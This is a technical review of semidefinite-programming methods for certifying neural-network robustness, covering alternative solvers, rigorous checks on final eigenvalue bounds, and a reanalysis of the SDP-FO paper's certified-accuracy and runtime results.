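| Conditional gradient with sketching | m dual variables and a thin n-by-R matrix | One rough eigenvector | About 1/δ²·⁵ matrix-vector products in total | After repair |

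The multipliers from any of these methods are easy to repair. This requires only setting negative entries to zero and computing one eigenvalue to evaluate f. The resulting bound may still be too loose to be useful. With 10,000 activations, a bound accurate to 0.1 requires an eigenvalue accurate to 0.00002.

This makes the worst-case step count very large. d'Aspremont and El Karoui (2012), *A Stochastic Smoothing Algorithm for Semidefinite Programming*, give it as D²/δ² subgradient steps to minimise a largest eigenvalue to within δ, where D is the diameter of the region searched. With D = 1 and δ = 0.00002, that is 2.5 billion steps. For the four-layer classifier, an error of 0.1 in the bound corresponds to δ of about 0.00018. The formula then gives about 30 million steps, but SDP-FO came that close in 15,000. The formulas are better for comparing methods than for predicting running times,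 and d'Aspremont and El Karoui call them coarse predictors.

**Spectral bundle.** A bundle method builds a model of the objective from current and past eigenvectors, whereas a subgradient method uses each eigenvector once. In the version Ding and Grimmer analyse, each step minimises this model plus a penalty on the distance from the best point so far. If the true objective falls by at least a set fraction of the predicted decrease, the method moves to the new point. Otherwise it stays at the current point and uses the new eigenvectors to improve the model. The bound at the current point therefore never rises. The model can also show how much further the bound could fall within a given region, which would help decide when to abandon a query.

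The method condenses the older information into one number per constraint and two others, so it doesn't store a full matrix. With a single current eigenvector and no past ones, the small SDP has two unknowns and an explicit solution. Larger bundles take more computation, but they can improve the rate of convergence because they can track several of the eigenvalues that merge near the optimum. Ding and Grimmer prove that if the bundle includes at least as many current eigenvectors as there are merging eigenvalues, and strict complementarity holds, convergence eventually becomes linear, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

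The number of merging eigenvalues is at least the rank of the SDP's solution, which is not known in advance for a network. *Scalable Semidefinite Programming* (Yurtsever, Tropp and colleagues, 2019) quotes a general result that guarantees a solution of rank at most √(2(m + 1)), or about 283 for a network with 10,000 activations and 40,000 constraints. Storing 283 eigenvectors takes only 11 MB. A first-order method for the small SDP needs on the order of 283³ operations per iteration, or 23 million, which is manageable, but an interior-point method would need about 283⁶, or 5 × 10¹⁴. The main difficulty is computing hundreds of nearly equal eigenvalues accurately at every step. A smaller bundle might still help, and it is the most worthwhile of the alternatives here to try because it can use the same passes through the network as SDP-FO. Ding and Grimmer's version leaves the multipliers unrestricted,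 so it would have to be extended to keep them non-negative.

**Smoothing.** Nesterov's method replaces the largest eigenvalue by μ log Σ exp(λᵢ/μ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. This smooth function is never below the largest eigenvalue and exceeds it by at most μ log n, so it also gives a valid bound. Its smoothness allows accelerated gradient methods, which account for the better rate in the table. However, every eigenvalue contributes to the gradient, so computing it requires a matrix exponential. This takes about as much work as a full eigendecomposition, according to *Smooth Optimization with Approximate Gradient* by d'Aspremont. Arora and Kale's method, which the reviewer also suggested, has the same bottleneck, according to *A randomized Mirror-Prox method for solving structured large-scale matrix saddle-point problems* (2011).

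On CNN-A-Mix in 2020, a full eigendecomposition took about 3,000 times as long as a Lanczos run. Smoothing, which needs a full eigendecomposition at each step, would have had to finish in 50 steps to take no longer than 150,000 ordinary steps using Lanczos. Some variants of smoothing need less computation because, as d'Aspremont shows, the gradient need not be exact, so a few leading eigenvalues are sometimes enough.

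d'Aspremont and El Karoui instead add a small random rank-one matrix before computing the leading eigenvector. The gradient of the largest eigenvalue changes sharply when the top two eigenvalues are close, and the random addition tends to separate them. This needs only matrix-vector products, and it reduces the number of steps to about D√n/δ. But each step may have to average many eigenvectors, and multiplying the two counts gives a total of at least D²/δ², no better than the plain method. The gain comes when projecting the variables back onto the feasible region is expensive. In SDP-FO the projection is almost free, so random smoothing offers little beyond the chance to compute eigenvectors in parallel.

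The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) updates the primal matrix and the dual variables in turn. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) describes the version by Wen, Goldfarb and Yin. Each step solves a linear system for the constraint multipliers, projects a dense matrix onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices, and uses the results to update the primal matrix. The linear system has one unknown per constraint, as in an interior-point method, but its matrix stays the same and needs to be factorised only once. *Local Linear Convergence of the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2025) establishes a linear rate near the solution under strict complementarity. Hart notes that convergence to a pair of optimal solutions relies on Slater's condition, which the SDPs of deep networks may violate.

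The projection has become much faster on recent GPUs. *Factorization-free Orthogonal Projection onto the Positive Semidefinite Cone with Composite Polynomial Filtering* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids the eigendecomposition. Projection applies the ReLU function to the eigenvalues, replacing negative ones with zero. The paper approximates this function by a chain of low-degree polynomials, which a GPU can evaluate with matrix multiplications alone. On an NVIDIA B200, projecting a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix takes about 55 milliseconds in half precision and 400 in single precision. The single-precision version is up to twice as fast as NVIDIA's eigendecomposition. The eigendecomposition must therefore take less than about a second, compared with the five minutes reported in 2020.

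Dense methods may therefore now be practical at around 10,000 activations, although Lanczos would also run faster on the new hardware. Accuracy is now the bigger concern. Kang and colleagues' half-precision projection has a relative error of about 0.001, and they report that an SDP solver using it reaches solutions of moderate accuracy. First-order solvers commonly stop when their residuals, which measure how far the optimality conditions are violated, fall below a threshold between 0.01 and 0.0001. If a residual of 0.0001 left an eigenvalue of −0.0001, the repair would add 0.5 to the bound at this network size. The multipliers might still be a good starting point for SDP-FO, which minimises the repaired bound directly.

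*Spectral Deflation for Factorization-Free Matrix Filtering in Muon and Semidefinite Programming* (2026) introduces a projection that gave lower residuals than the plain half-precision projection after 10,000 ADMM steps, in similar projection time, on four graph-partitioning SDPs with n between 5,000 and 7,000. Other recent GPU solvers handle far larger matrices by storing only thin factors. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that one of them, cuLoRADS, solved certain SDPs with 170 million rows within minutes.

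**Conditional gradient with sketching.** SketchyCGAL, the method of Yurtsever and colleagues, builds up the primal solution from rank-one matrices, each formed from one roughly computed eigenvector. Instead of storing the full solution matrix, it stores a sketch, the product of that matrix with a fixed, thin random matrix. The sketch is easy to update, and at the end it yields a low-rank approximation of the solution. Yurtsever and colleagues solved a graph-cutting SDP whose matrix has more than 20 million rows on the equivalent of a laptop. They list neural network certification among the possible applications.

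A verifier cannot use the approximate primal solution as a certificate, because the solution may violate the constraints slightly and its objective can lie below the SDP's true optimum. The method also maintains dual variables, which give a valid bound after repair, with the same loss of tightness as for ADMM. The primal solution could still be useful for diagnosis. If it nearly satisfies the constraints and its objective is well above zero, the relaxation is probably too loose for that query, and more steps of SDP-FO are unlikely to help.

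## Checking that the final bound is valid

An SDP-FO run returns a list of multipliers. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid upper bound, as long as the bound is computed correctly. Most of the formula is simple arithmetic, but s, the smallest eigenvalue of A = diag(κ) − M(λ), is harder to compute correctly.

### How an eigenvalue error moves the bound

A Lanczos estimate of s is never too low, but it can be too high, which makes the repair too small. A then keeps a negative eigenvalue, and the computed bound is too low, which is the unsafe direction. If the estimate is negative and too high by d, the bound is too low by (N + 1)d/2. With 10,000 activations, an error of 0.0001 in the eigenvalue shifts the bound by 0.5. On the four-layer digit classifier, where N + 1 is 1,135, the same error shifts it by 0.06.

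The one-neuron example shows how this can change a verdict. At the multipliers used earlier, the matrix was

A = [[0, 1, −2], [1, 1, −2], [−2, −2, 4]],

with a smallest eigenvalue of −0.854 and a correct bound of ½ + ½ × 3 × 0.854 = 1.781. The unit vector (2, 0, 1)/√5 points only about 12 degrees away from the true eigenvector, and it gives vᵀAv = −0.80. A solver that settled for this estimate would report a bound of 1.70. If the property to prove were 2y − x ≤ 1.75, the solver would declare success. The property happens to be true, because the real maximum is 1, but these multipliers don't prove it: after the repair adds 0.80, the matrix still has an eigenvalue of −0.054. With an estimate above −⅓, the reported bound would fall below 1, and the solver could certify something false.

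A small residual does not guarantee a valid bound. The residual is the length of Av − θv, where θ is the estimated eigenvalue, and eigenvalue routines often stop when it is small. A small residual proves that some eigenvalue lies near θ, but there may be a lower one. For instance, (0, 2, 1)/√5 is an exact eigenvector of the matrix above, with eigenvalue 0. Lanczos started from that vector would stop after one round with a residual of zero and a supposed bound of 0.5. A random start avoids this exact coincidence, but it can still have a very small component along the eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue.

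The average error of 0.14 on CNN-A-Mix is tolerable while the solver is still improving the multipliers, but it is too large for deciding whether an image is verified, since an image with a Lanczos bound of −0.10 would typically have an exact bound just above zero.

The published algorithm returns the lowest bound over all steps. If the bounds come from Lanczos, this favours steps where the error happened to be large, so when an accurate check fails narrowly, it is worth checking a few other late iterates before giving up.

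### One exact eigendecomposition at the end

Dathathri and colleagues recompute the smallest eigenvalue at the end with SciPy's non-iterative `eigh` routine. All their reported bounds use this value, so Lanczos error does not affect their results.

The check needs the dense matrix, which has (N + 1)² entries, and its running time grows with the cube of N. The paper's main claim, that memory grows linearly with the number of activations, therefore holds for the iterations but not for the step that turns their result into a certificate. The running times in the table are scaled up from the five minutes reported for CNN-A-Mix, assuming that network has 10,000 activations.

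| Activations | Dense matrix, double precision | Time at the 2020 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 5 minutes |
| 20,000 | 3.2 GB | 40 minutes |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 9.5 years |

These figures are for one image and one wrong class. Kang and colleagues' GPU timings suggest that the times are now overestimates, but at 100,000 activations the matrix would still fill the memory of most large GPUs. Dathathri and colleagues concede that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger models.

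The routine is "exact" only in that it doesn't stop early; it still makes rounding errors. In double precision these are harmless in practice. If the largest eigenvalue is about 10 and N is 10,000, a pessimistic estimate of the rounding error is 10⁻¹¹, which moves the bound by less than a millionth. In single precision the same estimate gives 0.006, enough to move the bound by 30. Rounding errors usually largely cancel, so the real shift would probably be far smaller, but a proof shouldn't rely on that. JAX uses single precision by default, so it is safest to switch to double precision to build and decompose the matrix.

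### Probabilistic bounds from a longer Lanczos run

For networks too large for a dense matrix, Dathathri and colleagues suggest using high-confidence error bounds for Lanczos, though they didn't need them themselves. The standard ones come from Kuczyński and Woźniakowski, who in 1992 analysed what happens when the starting vector points in a uniformly random direction. Urschel (2020), in *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*, restates their results. After k rounds on a matrix with n rows, the probability that the error exceeds a fraction δ of the spectral range is at most

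1.648 √n · exp(−√δ (2k − 1)).

The spectral range is the distance between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The formula holds for every symmetric matrix and needs no information about the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues, which SDP-FO tends to shrink. Urschel gives the example of a matrix from a discretised differential equation, for which the usual gap-based estimate is uninformative after any number of rounds, while the gap-free estimate still shrinks roughly as 1/k².

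This guarantee requires a much longer run. Suppose n is 10,001, the spectral range is 10, and the accepted failure probability is one in a million. With 200 rounds, the formula guarantees an eigenvalue error of at most 0.023, which allows an error of more than 100 in the bound. Guaranteeing the bound to within 0.1 takes about 6,700 rounds, or 2,100 if the range is 1. At the published speed of 200 rounds in 0.1 seconds, 6,700 rounds take a few seconds, plus the time to keep the vectors perpendicular. A user would then add 0.1 to the Lanczos bound and report the sum.

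Storing 6,700 vectors in double precision takes about 0.5 GB, not much less than the dense matrix. The saving grows with the network because the number of rounds increases only a little faster than √N. With 100,000 activations and the same range, the check would take about 22,000 rounds and 18 GB, against 80 GB for the dense matrix. Its memory use is of order N^1.5, which is more than the iterations need but less than an eigendecomposition needs.

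The spectral range is also unknown, but we can bound it using the same run. Lanczos also estimates the largest eigenvalue, and with the same probability, that estimate is off by at most a fraction δ of the range. The true range is then at most the estimated range divided by 1 − 2δ.

The guarantee holds only if the starting vector is independent of the matrix. By default, jax_verify reuses one starting vector, so the solver spends thousands of steps choosing multipliers that give a good bound with that particular vector. The user should draw a new starting vector for the final check, after fixing the multipliers. The failure probabilities also add up across queries. With 500 images, nine queries per image and a failure probability of one in a million per query, the chance that at least one eigenvalue bound is wrong is up to 0.45%. Reducing the probability per query to one in a trillion takes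 only about 73% more rounds. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors.

Two refinements may reduce the work. *Computing probabilistic bounds for extreme eigenvalues of symmetric matrices* (van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst, 1999) derives bounds from the Lanczos run itself. It also shows how to estimate, after each round, the maximum number of rounds still needed to reach a given tolerance, so a user could stop early on an easy matrix. *Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues* (2021) obtains probability bounds by a simpler argument than the 1992 one, using random vectors with independent entries.

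### A shifted Cholesky test

A verifier only needs to check that a proposed repair t is large enough, which it can do without computing s. The repair is large enough if A + tI has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. Cholesky factorisation can test this. It eliminates the rows of a symmetric matrix one at a time and takes the square root of a pivot at each stage. In exact arithmetic, the pivots are all positive if and only if the eigenvalues are.

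In the one-neuron example, a repair of 0.80 gives pivots of 0.80, 0.55 and −0.65, so the factorisation fails at the last row, which shows that the estimate is bad. A repair of 0.86 gives pivots of 0.86, 0.70 and 0.06, so the factorisation succeeds. This proves a bound of ½ + ½ × 3 × 0.86 = 1.79, only slightly above the best value for those multipliers.

On a computer, rounding could turn a slightly negative pivot into a positive one. *Verification of Positive Definiteness* (Rump, 2006) accounts for this by subtracting a small number c, derived from the matrix's size and diagonal entries, from the diagonal. It proves that if ordinary floating-point Cholesky then runs to completion, the original matrix is positive definite. The proof covers every rounding error and underflow, provided that the hardware and software meet their specifications. A breakdown doesn't prove that the matrix isn't positive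 definite. It may mean only that t is too close to the limit, and the remedy is to raise t a little and try again.

The simplest version of c is about n · 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of the diagonal entries. For a matrix with 10,001 rows and diagonal entries averaging 1, this is 10⁻⁸, which adds less than 0.0001 to the network's bound. In single precision, c would be about 6 and the test would be useless. The entries of A also contain rounding errors from their own computation. Rump shows that if the test still succeeds after also subtracting a bound on these errors, every matrix within that margin is positive definite.

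A Cholesky factorisation needs several times fewer operations than an eigendecomposition and can exploit sparsity. Rump tested a matrix with 90,449 rows and about 49 non-zero entries per row in 101 seconds on a 1.2 GHz laptop. The rigorous version took less than 1% longer than a plain factorisation.

Similar savings are possible for neural networks. If the rows of A are in layer order and the leading row is moved to the end, then outside that last row the only non-zero blocks lie within a layer or between neighbouring layers. Elimination creates no new non-zero blocks, so for 50 layers of 2,000 neurons the factor takes 2.4 GB instead of 40 GB, and the work falls more than 300-fold. A convolutional network with two or three very wide layers gains much less. This is still the best check described here for anyone who wants a real proof and can store the factor.

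### Interval arithmetic

Another rigorous approach is to compute an approximate eigendecomposition and bound its error. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) describes how VSDP, a package for verified semidefinite programming, does this. VSDP multiplies the computed eigenvectors and eigenvalues together, subtracts the result from the original matrix, and bounds the difference E with interval arithmetic, which rounds outwards so that the computed range contains the true value. By Weyl's theorem, each eigenvalue is within the norm of E of its computed value. Subtracting that norm from the smallest computed eigenvalue therefore gives a guaranteed lower limit on s. The guarantee is as strong as Rump's, and the method gives limits on all the eigenvalues, but it requires a full decomposition and several dense matrices.

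Jansson and colleagues used VSDP to compute a rigorous bound from the dual side, which is what a network verifier needs, for all 85 standard test problems they tried. Of these, 32 were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the data can remove every feasible primal solution. Success on these problems is encouraging for deep networks whose SDPs have no interior. However, a solver's report of normal termination is poor evidence that its bound is valid. SDPT3, which supplied the approximate solutions, gave no warning on 27 of the 32 ill-posed problems. On a tiny problem that Jansson and colleagues devised, SDPT3 returned a primal value below the dual value in five of six settings, which weak duality rules out, and it reported normal termination in four of those five.

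In those tests, computing the dual-side bound took a median of 4.5% of the solver's time. Jansson writes that "safety comes almost for free", which is true after an interior-point solver because such a solver already uses dense matrices. After SDP-FO, the same check can need far more memory than the whole optimisation.

Gershgorin's theorem gives a rigorous check that needs only linear memory, but it is very loose. For each row, the theorem takes the diagonal entry minus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, and s is at least the smallest of these results. Computing the row sums takes about one forward and one backward pass with the weights replaced by their absolute values. In the one-neuron example, the lower bound on s is −3 instead of −0.854, which gives a final bound of 5 instead of 1.781.

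### A solver with a machine-checked proof

In November 2026, Hart presented what appears to be the first formally verified SDP solver. He wrote an alternating-direction solver in Rust, then directed Claude to write the proof in Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against mathematical specifications. The proof is almost 18,000 lines long.

The proof shows that if the solver stops because it has met its accuracy criterion, the solution it returns has small residuals. It also shows that the primal solution approximately satisfies the constraints of the user's original problem, and that converting the problem to standard form leaves the objective unchanged.

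The proof does not show that the solver converges, or even that it always returns without crashing. It also treats floating-point operations as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Hart chose this to separate the mathematics of the code from the effects of rounding, but it means the proof does not cover the rounding errors that Rump's test and interval arithmetic control.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a returned bound is valid. The solver keeps its dual matrix free of negative eigenvalues, but that matrix satisfies the dual equations only up to a small residual. The matrix defined by the multipliers can therefore have a slightly negative eigenvalue, and the dual objective can fall on the wrong side of the optimum. A valid bound requires a correction for the residual. In SDP-FO's scaling, with 10,000 activations, a residual with norm 10⁻⁶ requires a correction of 0.005. Adding this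 step to the proof looks feasible, at least in exact arithmetic, but using the solver on a large network does not look feasible because, like other alternating-direction methods, it uses dense matrices.

Verifying a network also doesn't require proving the solver correct. Hart contrasts this approach with certificate validation, in which a separate trusted program checks each output. Validation suits SDP-FO well, since bugs in the solver can't invalidate a certificate that passes an independent check. The checker needs only the network, the property, the activation bounds and the multipliers, and for 10,000 activations the multipliers take up less than a megabyte. Hart reports that Martin-Dorel and Roux have already verified a floating-point test for positive semidefiniteness in the proof assistant Rocq, although the test applies only to a restricted class of SDPs.

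### The network that actually runs

Even a flawless certificate applies only to the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, in ways that depend on the precision, the hardware and the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features and change their behaviour accordingly. They found that these networks could mislead every verifier they tested.

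A network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident, so the result matters most when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. Verifying the deployed code directly would avoid the problem, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that software verifiers don't scale well to large networks.

 That paper (2025) adds that the difficulty pushes practitioners back to models with infinite precision, or to testing without any proof.

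### Judging a reported certificate

- **Activation bounds.** Find out which method produced them and whether it rounds outwards. If they are wrong, no eigenvalue check can rescue the result.
- **Final eigenvalue.** Look for an eigendecomposition, a Cholesky test or an interval bound at the final multipliers. A plain Lanczos value proves nothing, however small its residual.
- **Probability.** If the guarantee is probabilistic, check that the starting vector was new, and ask for the number of rounds and the total failure probability over all queries.
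- **Precision.** Expect double precision for the final check, including the construction of the matrix.
- **Margin.** Compare the bound's distance below zero with (N + 1)/2 times the possible eigenvalue error.
- **Attacks.** Reject any bound that lies below a value an attack has already reached.
- **Coverage.** A robustness claim needs a valid bound for every wrong class.
- **Reproducibility.** Prefer results that come with the multipliers, so that someone else can repeat the check without rerunning the solver.

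## What was certified, how tightly and at what cost

In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used SDP-FO to certify image classifiers with up to about 20,000 activations. Earlier SDP work on such networks had stopped at around 1,000. They also certified the decoder of an autoencoder. SDP-FO's bounds were close to the results of the best attacks on the small networks but much looser on the largest ones, and a single hard query could take hours.

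### Networks, images and baselines

Five of the classifiers are fully connected networks for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each has about 1,000 activations and uses trained weights from earlier papers. One, MLP-Adv, is the four-layer classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues that earlier sections used as an example.

The others are convolutional networks for MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. CNN-A has about 200,000 weights and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B about 2 million weights and 20,000 activations. Both have two convolutional layers followed by one fully connected hidden layer. The MNIST version of CNN-A is smaller because its images are smaller and have only one colour channel. Its layers add up to about 5,600 activations, assuming a stride of 2 in the second convolution. (The paper lists a stride of 1, but that would give CNN-A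 far more than 200,000 weights.)

The end of each network's name shows how it was trained. "Nor" networks were trained only on clean images, "Adv" networks on PGD attacks, and "Mix" networks on the average of the clean and attacked losses. On CIFAR-10, the training attacks normally had a radius of 2.2/255, just above the tested radius of 2/255. The suffix "-4" marks networks trained at 4.4/255 instead. Two MNIST networks, MLP-SDP and MLP-LP, are not verification-agnostic, because each was trained to do well under a particular bound.

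The main test used 500 images per network. For each image and each wrong class, a PGD attack gave a lower bound on the worst case and SDP-FO gave an upper bound. An image counted as verified only if all nine upper bounds were below zero. The LP relaxation ran on the same images. Dathathri and colleagues took the numbers for the interior-point SDP and for mixed-integer programming (MIP), an exact method that branches on which neurons are active, from earlier papers.

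### Verified accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Nominal accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. The last column, PGD accuracy minus SDP-FO's verified accuracy, is the share of images on which the attack failed but which the solver could not certify.

| Network | Data and radius | Nominal | PGD | SDP-FO | LP | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
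| MLP-SDP | MNIST, 0.1 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 | 1.2 |
| MLP-LP | MNIST, 0.1 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 1.0 |
| MLP-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 | 2.4 |
| MLP-Adv-B | MNIST, 0.1 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 | 4.8 |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.6 | 80.0 | 43.4 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| MLP-Nor | MNIST, 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
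| CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 | 31.2 |

The best-known result is for CNN-A-Adv on MNIST at radius 0.1. Of the 500 images, the LP certified 2 and SDP-FO certified 439, while 476 were still classified correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10 the gain over the LP is also large, but a large share of the images was neither certified nor successfully attacked. With 500 images, sampling error alone is about ±3 percentage points for the MNIST result and ±4 for the CIFAR-10 results.

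The LP was a weak baseline for the convolutional networks. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that Tjeng and Tedrake had already used MIP to certify an adversarially trained convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1, with a certified error of 7.2%. That was a different network, so the figure isn't directly comparable with SDP-FO's certified accuracy of 87.8%, but it shows that such networks could be verified before 2020. Dathathri and colleagues had no MIP figures for their own convolutional networks. On the fully connected networks, MIP certified fewer images than SDP-FO, with 34.4% against 79.2% on MLP-Adv-B and 6.0% against 28.0% on MLP-Nor. An exact method that finished on every image would certify at least as many as any relaxation, so MIP must have left many images undecided. Later verifiers based on linear bounds have certified more images than SDP-FO on these convolutional networks,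 in far less time.

MLP-Nor is the only network in the experiments that was trained without any defence. It is also one of the smallest, and it was tested at half the usual MNIST radius. SDP-FO certified 60% of its images that survived the attack, compared with 92% for CNN-A-Adv at radius 0.1. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about adversarially trained networks than about ordinary ones.

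At radius 0.3, the classifier withstood PGD on 80.0% of images, but SDP-FO certified only 43.4%, just over half of those. The caption says SDP-FO was tested on 100 images, which can't be right because 43.4% of 100 is not a whole number. It is exactly 217 out of 500, so the test probably used the same 500 images as the others. If it did use about 100, the 95% margin of error would be nearly 10 points.

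### Why a larger training radius helps

Dathathri and colleagues found that training at a larger radius made networks easier to verify at a smaller one, at a considerable cost in clean accuracy. Four versions of CNN-A on CIFAR-10, all tested at 2/255, show the effect:

| Training | Training radius | Nominal | PGD | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv | 2.2/255 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
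| Adv | 4.4/255 | 56.4 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Mix | 2.2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| Mix | 4.4/255 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |

One likely reason is that a network trained to withstand shifts of 4.4/255 should have some margin to spare at 2/255, so even a fairly loose bound can fall below zero. Another is that such training may leave fewer neurons that switch between active and inactive within the smaller range, which would help the LP most.

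The Adv rows fit the second reason well. When the training radius doubled, the share certified by the LP rose from 5.8% to 38.9%, almost matching SDP-FO, whose result hardly changed. But nobody counted the switching neurons in these networks, so this explanation is still a guess.

The Adv and Mix networks trained at 2.2/255 have exactly the same SDP-FO and LP figures, although their clean accuracies differ by 5.5 points. This may be coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely, so it would be unwise to count the two rows as separate evidence. The duplication matters because the paper also concludes that Mix training makes networks less verifiable than Adv training. The results at a radius of 8/255 clearly support that conclusion, with SDP-FO certifying 18.0% of images for Adv and 9.0% for Mix. For the networks trained at 4.4/255, the LP results support it but the SDP-FO results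 do not, because SDP-FO certified more images on the Mix network.

MLP-Adv's training radius also helped it reach 91.0%. Raghunathan and colleagues trained it on attacks of radius 0.3, three times the radius at which both papers verified it. It is verification-agnostic by the usual definition, but its result shouldn't be taken as typical of networks trained at the verification radius.

### Relaxation gap and optimisation gap

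To separate the two gaps, Dathathri and colleagues used MLP-Adv, which is small enough for MOSEK to solve the same SDP almost exactly. For each of ten random test images, they used the wrong class that PGD brought closest to outscoring the correct one. They chose the constraints so that both solvers had the same relaxation.

MOSEK's bound was 0.80 above the PGD value on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. SDP-FO's bound was on average 0.10 above MOSEK's, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The solver therefore accounted for about one ninth of the total gap between SDP-FO's bound and the PGD value. The rest came from the relaxation, or from PGD failing to find the worst input.

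Ten random images may not represent the ones that decide verified accuracy. On the images that the interior-point SDP failed to certify, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the right class still led by 1.2 on average after a PGD attack. The bound for an uncertified image is at or above zero, so it exceeds the attack's value by at least that lead. The gap on these images therefore averaged at least 1.2, which is 1.5 times the average on the ten random ones. If the solver's share stayed near 0.10, the relaxation would be even more clearly to blame, but no one measured that share on the hard images.

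The result also covers only one network, with 1,134 activations. Nothing comparable exists for the convolutional networks, because MOSEK could not solve their SDPs.

### What better intermediate bounds changed

If the relaxation is the main problem, tightening it should help more than running the solver for longer. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on MLP-Adv by using CROWN instead of interval arithmetic to compute the activation ranges before the solver ran. Verified accuracy rose from 83.0% to 91.2%. PGD accuracy was 93.4%, so the undecided share fell by almost four fifths, from 10.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

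This also accounts for most of SDP-FO's apparent lead over the interior-point solver. The paper's main comparison gives MLP-Adv a verified accuracy of 91.0% with SDP-FO and 82% with the interior-point method, but the 82% comes from Raghunathan and colleagues, who used interval arithmetic. With interval arithmetic, SDP-FO reached 83.0%. The remaining one-point difference is within sampling error, since the 82% was measured on 1,000 images and the 83.0% on 500. On the same relaxation, a first-order solver can come close to an accurate interior-point solver, as SDP-FO did here, but can't beat it.

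The paper's main text describes CROWN bounds, but an appendix says the main experiments used interval arithmetic. The 91.0% reported for MLP-Adv in the main results was clearly obtained with CROWN bounds.

SDP-FO certified 85.2% on MLP-SDP, against 80% for the interior-point method, and CROWN bounds can't explain the difference. MLP-SDP has a single hidden layer, so each hidden neuron's input is a weighted sum of independent pixels, and interval arithmetic already finds its exact range. Dathathri and colleagues nevertheless suggest in the published paper that CROWN bounds also helped on this network. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked about the difference and doubted that it came from using different test images.

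Two other causes are plausible. SDP-FO's weights κ impose a box constraint on the last hidden layer, the only one in this network, and the earlier SDP had no such constraint. The two papers may also have allowed different inputs. The earlier formulas let a black pixel become darker than black, and ruling this out would roughly halve the range of most pixels in a digit image. The LP baseline's results suggest that the inputs did differ. On this network, the LP certified 3% of images in the 2018 paper and 39.5% in the 2020 paper. This difference is far too large to be sampling error, and a box constraint in the SDP could not cause it.

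Intermediate bounds matter even more for deeper networks. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) used a different SDP solver on three robustly trained MNIST networks with 4, 6 and 9 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The SDP became loose beyond six hidden layers without intermediate bounds, but with them it stayed much tighter at all three depths than an LP given the same bounds.

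### Hours per query

All the SDP-FO runs used a single P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Dathathri and colleagues report that each instance took at most about 15 minutes for the fully connected networks and 3 hours for the convolutional ones, and that most finished sooner. They compare this with 25 minutes for the interior-point solver on a fully connected network, using a 4-core CPU.

The paper doesn't define an instance, and the time needed to verify an image differs ninefold depending on the definition. An instance is almost certainly one image paired with one wrong class, because a verification instance in jax_verify holds a single Lagrangian, and therefore a single objective. The step counts also fit this definition. On CIFAR-10 the solver ran for up to 150,000 steps, which in 3 hours allows 0.07 seconds per step, close to the 0.1 seconds reported for 200 Lanczos iterations. If the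 3 hours covered all nine wrong classes, each step would have taken 0.008 seconds, which is too fast.

A convolutional network could therefore need up to 27 GPU-hours per image. For CNN-A-Mix, 265 of the 500 images survived the attack, and certifying each of them against nine classes would take up to about 7,200 GPU-hours. Early stopping would reduce this a lot. SDP-FO failed to certify 67 images, each with at least one query that ran to the limit, so the total was at least about 200 GPU-hours. These figures are calculated from the paper's limits, since it doesn't report totals.

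The 25-minute figure for the interior-point solver is also ambiguous, because Raghunathan and colleagues describe it as the average time of an SDP computation "per example", which could mean one wrong class or all nine. If it means one class, SDP-FO was faster on small networks, since its slowest runs took about 15 minutes. If it means all nine, the interior-point solver took under 3 minutes per class, and SDP-FO may have been slower.

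The comparison is between a maximum on a GPU and an average on a CPU. SDP-FO's real advantage was that it could run on the convolutional networks at all. Solving separately for each wrong class still took up a large part of the computation, and Boyer and colleagues later removed the need for separate solves by covering every class in one SDP.

### The autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and then reconstructs the image from it. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number, so an image corresponds to a distribution over codes. Dathathri and colleagues asked whether the decoder would still reproduce an MNIST digit if every latent number moved by up to α standard deviations from its mean.

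The property is that the squared distance between the original image s and the decoder's output stays at or below a threshold τ:

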